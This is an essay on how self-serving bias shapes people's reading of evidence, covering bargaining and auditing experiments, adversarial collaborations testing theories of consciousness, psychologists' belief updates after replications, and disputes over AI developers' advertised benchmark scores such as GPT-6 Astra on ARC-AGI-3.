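*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their sides first, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis mostly favoured the hypothesis that the order made no difference. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged their replication successful, and attributed the Bayesian result to the much smaller effect they had observed in the "highly controlled environment of the laboratory".

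The 1995 experiment found a difference of 22 percentage points. Suppose a replication finds a difference of 6 points, with a standard error of 7. That result is about nine times as likely if there is no true difference as if the true difference is 22 points, but it is 1.4 times as likely if the true difference is 6 points as if there is none. A researcher who compares only "none" with "22 points" will therefore favour "none", even if there is a small effect.

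Blaming the laboratory for the small effect is a saving caveat that does only moderately well on the three tests. In the 1990s FindLaw's reviewer had already warned that very simple bargaining games might miss self-serving bias, because people need complicated facts to interpret them differently. This is some evidence of prior commitment, but it is weakened by the fact that Hippel and Hoeppner were repeating an experiment with a complicated case. The caveat does poorly on the symmetry test, because readers would probably have praised the tight control if the effect had been large. It does allow an independent check. Researchers could assign some pairs to bargain through computers and others across a table, and if the caveat is right, knowing one's side first should do more harm across the table. Until someone makes that comparison, it remains possible that the 1995 experiment overestimated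 the effect.

Hippel and Hoeppner also found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments could account for the whole effect on settlement. This supports the original explanation, though the experimenters did not assign those weightings at random.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tested a way to reduce the bias. They used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their course grades. After learning their sides and reading the papers, the students in 23 of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

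| | Ordinary instructions (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiffs' predicted award minus defendants' | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Babcock and colleagues went too far in concluding that students who listed weaknesses showed no self-serving bias. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a remaining difference of about $16,600, larger than the one in the 1993 experiment. But listing weaknesses did much more than a warning. In earlier work they had found that telling people about the bias did not reduce it. People who heard the warning expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

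The students may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Stark and Milyavsky quote the instructions as stating that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', so a student could have adjusted her prediction to match. They removed a sentence that they thought too suggestive and gave the exercise to some of their 468 law students. The exercise still reduced the bias in predictions of the award, but it did not remove the disagreement about what would be fair. Similarly, good or bad economic news changed what partisans believed about the economy but not whom they held responsible.

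Ideas of fairness may matter more than predictions in preventing agreement. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of P and the defendant expects one of D. At the start of the bargaining, the plaintiff should prefer any settlement above P − $25,000 to a fight that lasts to the end, and the defendant should prefer any settlement below D + $25,000. They can both gain from a deal whenever

P − D < $50,000

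In the ten pairs that never settled, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $41,800. A typical pair therefore had room for an early deal that both should have preferred. Some may have held out hoping the other side would give way. But in the 1993 experiment, differences over what was fair predicted failure to settle slightly better than differences over the likely award, and changing the legal fees had no clear effect. People seem willing to lose money to avoid a settlement they consider unfair.

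### Do professionals do better?

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of America's four largest accounting firms five problems to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company whose accounts they were checking had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for an investor.

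This is a symmetry test on groups of people, because both groups judged the same accounts. The client was imaginary, so nobody stood to lose any business. The auditors had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have made them more careful. A real auditor who fears losing a client might be more biased. But the experiment can't show which group was biased. Someone advising an investor may reasonably want more evidence before approving doubtful accounts, since a wrong approval could cost the investor a lot.

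In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and on university campuses, and had some of them act as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. The agents first gave an estimate of the company's value that both buyer and seller would see. They then gave the experimenter a private estimate, and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. An agent who knew he had exaggerated in public could have corrected this in private. The private estimates were still biased, which suggests that the agents believed what they had said in public.

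A reward of $3 may have been too small to make anyone think harder. But Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner in which students played prosecutors or defence lawyers, and offering them €100 for accurate predictions did not reduce their bias either. If company scientists behave like these students, a firm could believe the mistaken account it gives the press and give its board the same one.

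Experience doesn't seem to protect people much. Years of auditing made no difference to the auditors' answers. Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study of about 2,000 California civil trials, in which 61% of plaintiffs rejected an offer better than what they won in court, at an average cost of $43,100. Only 24% of defendants made the equivalent mistake, but it cost them $1,140,000 on average. The lawyers' years of practice and the rank of their law schools didn't affect how often they made these mistakes.

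These figures are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look. A plaintiff who refuses $50,000 for a one-in-three chance of $300,000 will usually end up with less, but the gamble is worth $100,000 on average. Plaintiffs' mistakes cost them about $26,000 per trial, and defendants' mistakes about $274,000. Before legal costs, therefore, plaintiffs as a group gained by going to court, even though most of them would have done better to settle. The defendants' refusals are harder to justify, unless a few enormous and unforeseeable awards account for most of their losses.

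Babcock and colleagues explain why people might learn so little from losing. Litigants would have to receive disappointing verdicts repeatedly to discover their own bias, and each time they could say the judge was unfair. Some judges are unfair, but a lawyer who has blamed ten of them should compare her predictions with those of someone who was not paid to win.

When other researchers asked practising lawyers about the weaknesses in their real cases, the lawyers became no less overconfident. The researchers suggested that people with more invested in a case may resist such exercises more. If so, listing weaknesses should also help students less when they have more to gain from winning. Stark and Milyavsky didn't test this, because their prizes of up to $100 were for accurate predictions rather than for winning.

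### From biased readers to biased research

Negotiators also choose which evidence counts. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that asked negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other school districts were comparable to their own. A union told that teachers in the next town earn less can accept the figure but say that the town is not comparable. The researchers found that self-serving judgments were related to failures to agree. But Autor points out that this was not an experiment and that negotiators may have answered strategically.

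A company that pays for research can choose its comparisons too, and it can influence the evidence before anyone interprets it. Suppose the firm with the blood test for kidney disease runs 20 trials and universities run another 20. The firm studies patients with advanced disease, which is easier to detect. It publishes all its successes but only three of its eight failures. In two of those three papers, the authors emphasise a small group of patients for whom the test worked and recommend the test anyway. The universities publish all their results and recommend the test only when it works.

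| | Firm's trials | University trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test works | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 points |
| The test works, published trials only | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 points |
| The authors recommend the test | 14 of 15 (93%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 43 points |

In this example, counting only the published recommendations gives a difference of 43 points between the firm and the universities. The choice of patients accounts for 10 of those points and selective publication for 20. The other 13 come from the firm's authors explaining evidence away by interpreting their results favourably.

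Researchers can look for each cause separately. They can compare the patients in the two sets of trials, and compare the published trials with a list of those the firm registered in advance. To measure biased interpretation, they can show the results, without the authors' names or conclusions, to readers who don't know who paid for the trial. Some of the difference may be reasonable. A firm might pay for a trial only after earlier work gives it good reason to expect success, while universities test less promising ideas.

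The 1995 bargaining experiment suggests a way to reduce biased interpretation. In a drug trial, the company's scientists could write their conclusions about "group A" and "group B" before learning which group took the drug. Like the participants who read the papers first, they would reach their conclusions before knowing which ones suited their side. They would be as likely to look for faults in a welcome result as in an unwelcome one. But this would not correct a bad choice of patients, and obvious side effects might reveal which group took the drug.

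### Interests without money

A professor with no money at stake who has spent twenty years developing a theory may want it to survive as much as a company wants to sell its product. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced competitors at international debating contests, where organisers randomly decide which side each person must argue. The debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their assigned side and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of argument with opponents and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

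The debaters wanted to win, but loyalty alone may be enough to bias people's judgment. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1954 study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their universities. Students from each university counted more fouls by the other team than that team's own supporters did.

Expectations can also affect the evidence itself. Autor describes an experiment by Saul Kassin, Christine Goldstein and Kenneth Savitsky in which people interrogated suspects about a staged theft. The experimenters told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. Other people who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator expected guilt and 30% otherwise, though this difference could be due to chance. They also thought suspects sounded more defensive when the interrogator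 expected guilt. Similarly, a scientist who expects a treatment to work might question patients in a way that produces encouraging answers, even without misreading any of them.

The reputations of people who study self-serving bias depend on it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff worked on all three original experiments with the motorcycle case, and Hippel and Hoeppner found a much smaller effect when they repeated one of them. The difference is a reason to give more weight to replications by people who did not propose the idea, but it doesn't show that the original researchers were biased, because chance or a change in procedure could also explain it.

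Unpaid researchers are therefore not necessarily neutral, so comparing paid researchers with them can give a misleading measure of bias. If university researchers dislike a company, their papers will make its scientists look more biased than they are. If a professor helped to invent the company's product, her work may share the company's bias and so conceal it. The auditing experiment has the same limitation, since nobody knows how often an auditor with no client would have approved the accounts. The bargaining experiment of 1995 is more useful because some participants made their estimates before they were given a side.

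Money and loyalty to a theory affect a field of research differently. Professors often favour competing theories, so their errors may partly cancel out unless nearly everyone in the field holds the same view. But the scientists a company pays to study its product all have a reason to want the same answer. The company can also decide which of their trials to fund and publish, whereas a professor usually controls only her own laboratory's work.

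## Rival scientists who fixed their predictions in advance

People who wait until they see a result to decide what it means already know which interpretation would suit them. In an adversarial collaboration, rival scientists design a study together and write down what each expects before anyone collects the data, which makes it easier to recognise an excuse invented afterwards. Scientists who have worked this way have rarely given up their theories, but psychologists with less at stake have changed their minds considerably after reading large replications.

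### How the method works

In the 1980s the psychologists Miriam Erez and Gary Latham disagreed about whether people work harder towards a goal they have helped to set. Erez's experiments suggested that they do, and Latham's suggested that it makes little difference. They compared their procedures and ran joint experiments, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator. Most of the disagreement came from how they assigned goals. Latham explained the reason for a goal, while Erez just told people what it was, and neither had thought this difference important.

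Kahneman later named this method adversarial collaboration. According to the introduction to his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he championed it as a replacement for the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. A forum post, also called *Adversarial Collaboration*, outlines the procedure he developed with Ralph Hertwig and Barbara Mellers. The rivals choose a neutral arbiter to settle disputes and agree on an experiment whose result should depend on who is right. Each then says what they expect and what result would change their mind. People with no stake usually run the experiment and analyse the results, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How Adversarial Collaboration Makes Better Science*.

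If the firm with the kidney test had planned its trial this way with a competitor, both would have had to approve the courier in writing. If the test then failed and the firm blamed the warm van, anyone could check whether it had accepted the van, asked for a thermometer or never considered the matter. The firm would also have claimed, by signing the plan, to be nearly sure that the blood would stay cold, so a failure would count more heavily against its test.

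No plan can anticipate every fault, so the firm could still be right to blame a fault nobody had imagined, though everyone would know that the caveat was new.

### Two theories of consciousness

One of the largest adversarial collaborations, run by the Cogitate consortium, tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, or IIT, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and the network responsible is probably at the back of the brain.

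*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. Its co-authors included Stanislas Dehaene, who defends workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory (IIT). *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reported the results of tests on 256 people.

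Participants watched for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers used fMRI to measure blood flow in the brains of 120 people, and they measured magnetic fields around the heads of 102 others. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Teams committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. For the scans and magnetic recordings, they refined their methods on a third of the participants and then tested the predictions on the rest.

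| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person is seeing? | Best at the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | They could tell faces from objects in both places, but could reliably tell which way a face was turned only at the back |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back continues throughout | The prefrontal cortex responds in a burst when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Activity continued at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts |
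| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | Neither, on the measure agreed in advance |

A second measure of synchrony, which the researchers added as an exploratory check, gave workspace theory some support. It showed brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that recognise faces and objects. Links among areas at the back of the brain were also brief, whereas IIT had predicted that they would last.

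Ferrante and colleagues considered the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, and the missing burst when a picture disappeared the most serious challenge to workspace theory. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain the missing burst, because the same analysis found pairs of bursts at ten electrodes in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same pictures appeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review of how researchers test theories of consciousness, reaches the same conclusion.

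### The case for IIT

IIT's proponents accepted that the study had not found sustained synchrony, but blamed several auxiliary assumptions, including the assumption that the electrodes covered the right places. Only 12 were in the early visual areas needed to test IIT's prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The patients' medical needs determine where electrodes go, so nobody could have known these numbers when the plan was agreed, but IIT's proponents could have asked for a minimum.

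This caveat is fair for the electrode data. The researchers calculated that those data were between 1.15 and 4.9 times as likely if the predicted synchrony did not exist as if it did. Someone who had given the prediction a 50% chance should therefore have lowered that to between 47% and 17%, depending on the calculation. The magnetic recordings, which don't depend on electrodes inside the skull, gave somewhat stronger evidence against the prediction, but IIT's proponents also object to how the researchers chose brain areas for that analysis.

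They also complained that the researchers had departed from the plan by including electrodes that were active only part of the time. This complaint passes the prior-commitment test, because the rule was written down before the results came in. But Ferrante and colleagues report getting similar results when they restricted the analysis to active electrodes.

The proponents had a weaker defense when they suggested that the synchrony might occur in slower brain rhythms. The plan had specified fast ones, which researchers associate with the firing of nerve cells. The study found synchrony in slower rhythms, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds, even though some pictures stayed on the screen for twice as long. Most of it also came from the brain's immediate response to the picture. So the prediction would have failed even if it had named slower rhythms.

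Another of their explanations is that people make more tiny eye movements after the first half-second, so different cells in the early visual areas take over and the synchrony seems to fade. Checking this doesn't require a new experiment, because the researchers tracked participants' eyes. If the explanation is right, synchrony should last longer in trials where the eyes stayed still.

The plan listed sustained synchrony as a critical prediction for IIT, but IIT's proponents can also argue that synchrony was never central to the theory. They identify an experience with a pattern of causes and effects within a network, and they think such a pattern is likely to produce synchrony but does not consist of it. Ferrante and colleagues concede that either side could revise its claims about the brain and keep the mathematical or computational core of its theory, which nobody can yet test directly.

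The plan did treat IIT's prediction about where in the brain researchers could read what a person was seeing as non-critical, because IIT concerns how a network affects itself, not what an outside observer can learn from it. Yet once the prediction succeeded, IIT's proponents counted it as support for their theory. This does poorly on the symmetry test, since the prediction's success can't help the theory much if its failure would hardly have hurt it.

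### The case for workspace theory

*GNW theoretical framework*, a reply from the other side, argues that the study "could not test the most central predictions" of workspace theory. Those predictions concern the difference between seeing something consciously and processing it unconsciously, but the participants saw every picture clearly.

Workspace theorists had studied this contrast for decades, so they did not invent its importance after the results. But Dehaene knew from the plan that the pictures would be clearly visible, and he had accepted that a missing burst would count against the theory. Ferrante and colleagues defend the choice of visible pictures by arguing that nobody could then blame a failure on weak signals. The experiment may therefore have failed to test the theory's most important prediction and still have refuted one that Dehaene had approved.

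The reply also does poorly on the symmetry test. It counts the prefrontal cortex's response to these same pictures as confirming "a non-trivial prediction" of the theory. If an experiment with clearly visible pictures can confirm a prediction about the prefrontal cortex's response when a picture appears, it can also count against a prediction about the response when the picture disappears.

Researchers could test the neglected contrast by showing pictures so faint that people sometimes miss them, but this wouldn't explain the missing burst. A defender might instead explain it by suggesting that participants paid no attention to the blank screen after each picture. Researchers could check this by asking people to press a button when the picture vanished and seeing whether the burst appeared. Ferrante and colleagues did check whether the bursts had come earlier than predicted, and found this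 pattern at only one prefrontal electrode.

Defenders of both theories have since co-written a plan for further tests on monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026). They include Tononi and Koch, as well as Lionel Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory. Researchers can choose where to put electrodes in an animal. If dense recordings from its early visual areas also fail to show sustained synchrony, IIT's defenders will no longer be able to blame the earlier failure on having only 12 electrodes.

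Lucia Melloni, one of the consortium's leaders, told the Templeton foundation that the rivals should agree beforehand to be willing to change their minds if the results go against them. Oscar Ferrante said in an interview on The Transmitter's *Brain Inspired* (2025) that people rarely or never change their minds, even after a collaboration like this. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports Kahneman's view that such a study can still be worthwhile, because other people may change their minds.

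### What the adversaries say about their own beliefs

*How Do Scientific Views Change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes several years of joint work by three laboratories with different theories of working memory, the limited store of information that people keep in mind while they think. In one set of experiments, participants had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Researchers who believe that memory and arithmetic use separate resources expected little interference, and those who believe that both compete for attention expected more. Each theory predicted some of the results but not others.

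Cowan and colleagues concluded that such work will not usually persuade senior researchers to switch to a rival's theory, but that it makes the theories more alike, because each side has to explain a growing body of evidence that all of them accept as sound. Lakatos might have approved if the revised theories also made successful new predictions. If each side only adds a qualification for every awkward result, the theories could converge without anyone learning which was right.

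*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that contacted 87 people from 18 collaborations and received replies from 29, who came from 13 of them. Of those who replied, 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One respondent said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider."

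Nobody said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own. Five people thought their opponent had not changed enough. They may have been right, since scientists whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer. An arbiter who had seen several of these projects had another explanation. He or she said the results usually showed that both sides had exaggerated, and gave neither a reason to change its mind entirely.

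The 34% figure is a poor guide to how often adversaries change their minds. Everyone who answered had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the survey missed people whose collaborations had broken down. If about ten people reported a change, the share among all 87 could be anywhere from 11% (if none of the others had changed) to 78% (if all of them had). The researchers also relied on people's memories of what they used to believe. Two of them, Tetlock and Cory Clark, have promoted adversarial collaboration for years, so they have a stake in its success.

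### Psychologists who read large replications

In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) asked psychologists, before the replication evidence arrived, how likely it was that certain published effects were real, meaning larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. A year or more later, he showed them the results of large replications of the same studies and asked again. His analysis covered 1,096 people.

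He compared their answers with a Bayesian benchmark, the confidence that each person should have reached by combining their own earlier estimate with the replication's results. The averages were:

| What the replication implied | Confidence before | Confidence after | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should become less confident | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| They should become more confident | 68% | 80% | 97% |

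The psychologists moved their confidence about 60% of the way to the benchmark when it should have fallen, and about 40% of the way when it should have risen. Tetlock's foxes had also moved about 60% of the way, and his hedgehogs much less. Loyalty to published findings can't explain the whole pattern, because the psychologists also reacted too weakly to evidence supporting those findings.

The benchmark assumes that each replication tested the same effect as the original study. Someone who doubts this can reasonably change their confidence less. If a psychologist who started at 63% decided, after seeing the result, that the replication had a 40% chance of having tested something different, she should end up at 0.4 × 63% + 0.6 × 5%, or about 28%, which matches the average answer. But McDiarmid also looked at people who considered the replication high quality and only slightly different from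 the original. When they should have become less confident, they still ended up at 17% on average, compared with a benchmark of 4%.

He also ran something close to a prior-commitment test. Some of the psychologists rated the replication's methods before they knew the results and again afterwards. If they had been inventing excuses, those who believed most strongly in an effect should have become more critical of a replication that failed to find it. One analysis slightly supported this idea and others did not.

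Personal involvement made little difference. McDiarmid asked how much people wanted future research to support each finding. When a replication went against a finding, those who wanted it to be true lowered their confidence more than others, partly because they had started out more confident. Among people who had started out equally confident, those one step higher on his five-step scale of involvement ended up only about two percentage points more confident.

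Wanting a finding to be true is a much weaker stake than having built a career on it. McDiarmid did not compare the original authors with the other participants. Some participants may also have guessed what he was studying and tried to look open-minded. His results are good evidence that ordinary readers in a field respond to replications, but they don't show how Dehaene or Tononi would respond to a result against their own theories.

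### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to ask people to consider the opposite, as Lord, Lepper and Preston did with readers of the death-penalty studies. This reduced bias more than telling them to be fair did, and it did so again in a second experiment, in which students tested their impressions of someone's personality. These results are direct evidence that people can be led to weigh evidence more evenly, but they come from students in short experiments, and a similar exercise, listing the weaknesses of one's own case, did not help practising lawyers.

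Journals can do more to correct the published record by using registered reports. Editors and reviewers judge a study's methods before anyone collects the data, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The format probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because researchers chose whether to use it and many of the registered reports were replications of doubtful findings. But it is hard to believe that psychologists are right 96% of the time, and many failures evidently don't appear in ordinary journals.

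Blind analysis prevents researchers from choosing a method because they like its answer. They work on data that someone has altered or relabelled, settle on an analysis, and only then see the real results. In 2023, Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues tested blind analysis with 120 teams analysing the same data. Some teams analysed an altered version first, and others wrote their plans without any data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often. Neither this experiment nor the comparison of registered reports measured whether anyone's beliefs changed. A scientist who analysed the data blind can still invent a caveat once she sees the answer.

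Adversarial collaboration should also improve the record because each side has a strong motive to look for faults in the other's predictions. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, Mayo quotes this argument from supporters of the method and endorses it. According to the survey, arbiters said that rivals left to themselves would have designed studies that gave confident and contradictory answers. This is plausible, and the arbiters watched the collaborations happen, but nobody has assigned some disputes to collaboration and others to the usual exchange of papers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

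The best evidence that any of these practices changes scientists' minds comes from McDiarmid, whose participants read replications that other researchers had planned and registered in advance. He didn't show them less carefully planned studies for comparison, so something other than the advance planning may have persuaded them. To find out whether adversaries also change their minds, researchers could ask them for numerical forecasts before a joint experiment, calculate how far each possible result should move those forecasts, and ask again afterwards. The AI-risk collaboration recorded its participants' forecasts before and after they considered arguments rather than an experimental result.

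## AI developers and test scores below what they advertised

The researchers who tested theories of consciousness agreed on their methods with their rivals before collecting data. AI developers rarely do this. They choose which tests to advertise, usually run the tests themselves, and can decide what an outsider's lower score means after seeing it. They have usually accepted the lower score but blamed the outsider's set-up or said that the outsider tested a different version of the model. Some of these explanations have turned out to be true, but even then the advertised score can mislead customers.

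### What a test score assumes

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Branford and Kraft (2026) define it similarly in *The Benchmark Trap*, but add that the tasks and scoring rule together are supposed to represent some ability. The harness is the software around a model in a test, including its tools, memory handling and number of attempts. Contamination occurs when test items appear in a model's training data, so the model may remember an answer instead of working it out.

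A benchmark score depends on auxiliary assumptions, as the hospital's trial of the kidney test did. If a model scores badly at fixing software bugs, it may lack the skill, the test harness may have limited its performance, the answer key may be wrong, or the testers may have used a different version from the one on sale. A high score may come from test questions that were in the model's training data, or from a lenient answer key.

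Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write a model's result on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the wording, r(h) is the effect of the model's settings, g(c) is the effect of context such as standing instructions, and εᵢ is random error. Averaging over a thousand questions removes most of the random error. But if the tester uses the same settings for every question, averaging does not reduce their effect, and the only way to measure it is to change the settings and rerun the test.

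Contamination is harder to measure, because developers seldom publish their training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes an accidental clue from one of the foundation's earlier benchmarks, which consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The testers gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as numbers, without saying which number stood for which colour, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning. This is good evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the answers to the hidden ones. The foundation suspects that developers' models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally", which would raise their scores even if no hidden puzzles had leaked.

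### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well AI systems learn unfamiliar games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the aim without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, and thinking doesn't count as an action. The best AI systems scored below 1% at first.

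By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to the harness. After each action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of it too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%.

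François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. One reason to rule out benchmark-specific harnesses is that their scores can vary widely between games. Noqta, a company blog, says that when ARC Prize tried a harness tuned to particular public games, an earlier Claude model scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

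OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ARC Prize had tested it on hidden games with both harnesses, and reports the best results as 62.7% and 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, old material summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hidden | 30.2% | – |
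| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", meaning that the test leaves almost no room for improvement. OpenAI argues that customers use the model with its memory intact, so a test that keeps deleting the model's reasoning measures a product nobody would buy. ARC Prize defends its lower score of 62.7% on the grounds that the standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model decide which notes to keep. ARC Prize thinks that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way.

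Neither side disputes the other's figure, and ARC Prize measured both. OpenAI's caveat does well on the independent-check test because it implied that Astra would also improve with the two settings, and Astra did at all six levels of reasoning effort. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the harness that preserved its context. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

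The caveat partly meets the test of prior commitment, because OpenAI published it five weeks before Astra's launch but only after Sol had done badly. OpenAI also mentions an earlier case in which a surprisingly low score led it to find that the testers' harness had dropped the model's reasoning. The fault was real, but this resembles motivated scepticism because a low score prompted the search both times. OpenAI had less reason to look for this fault after a success, though, since it is unlikely to raise a score.

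OpenAI did worst at comparing models under the same conditions. Its launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness, but didn't say that the other two had used the standard one. Astra leads Sol by 92 points in that table and by 55 when both use the same harness, so about 37 points of the advertised lead came from the change of harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. It adds that Opus 5 completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. That harness may have given more help than OpenAI's two settings, but the result makes it hard to treat 30.2% as the limit of what Opus 5 could do.

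ARC Prize also has a stake, because its reputation depends on setting tests that are hard for AI. Its testing policy says that it takes donations from AI companies, though it denies that donors influence its methods or results. Yet it conceded that one of its own predictions had failed. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games the systems could solve. With its context preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged this but said it did not make Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It says it had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

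Other numbers in OpenAI's announcement changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's listed rate of made-up answers on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% and then went back to 4.2%. The listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some changes favoured competitors, such as higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to its best estimates and that most tests vary by a few points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility that developers re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because developers are often still adjusting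 the model and the harness in the last days before a launch.

One of the changes was to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which went from 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published version. ARC Prize measured the first score at maximum reasoning effort and the second at a lower effort. OpenAI's stated rule is to report the best score at any effort, so it probably just switched to the highest of the six results. This makes little difference when the results are so close together, but picking the best of several runs can matter a lot on a noisier test.

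The news site EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both figures for Astra side by side on 28 October, and ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

### Earlier disputes over o3 and Llama 4

In December 2024 OpenAI said that its model o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics on which other models had solved less than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, tested the model and got about 10%. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, and with samples of that size a gap of 15 points is about four standard errors.

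Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing time or a different selection of problems. An OpenAI employee said that the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. If that explains the gap, the released o3 should also do worse on other hard tests, which outsiders could check. In December, a preview version had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first benchmark, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize later added a note to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI had confirmed the released model was not the one tested. ARC Prize then tested the released model at medium effort and got 53%.

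OpenAI's explanation was therefore right. The company had said in December that the high score needed a great deal of computing, and its chart had also included a lower score, close to what Epoch later found. Given that caveat, the claim that OpenAI had a system able to solve a quarter of the problems is defensible, but the impression that customers would get that system under the name o3 was still wrong.

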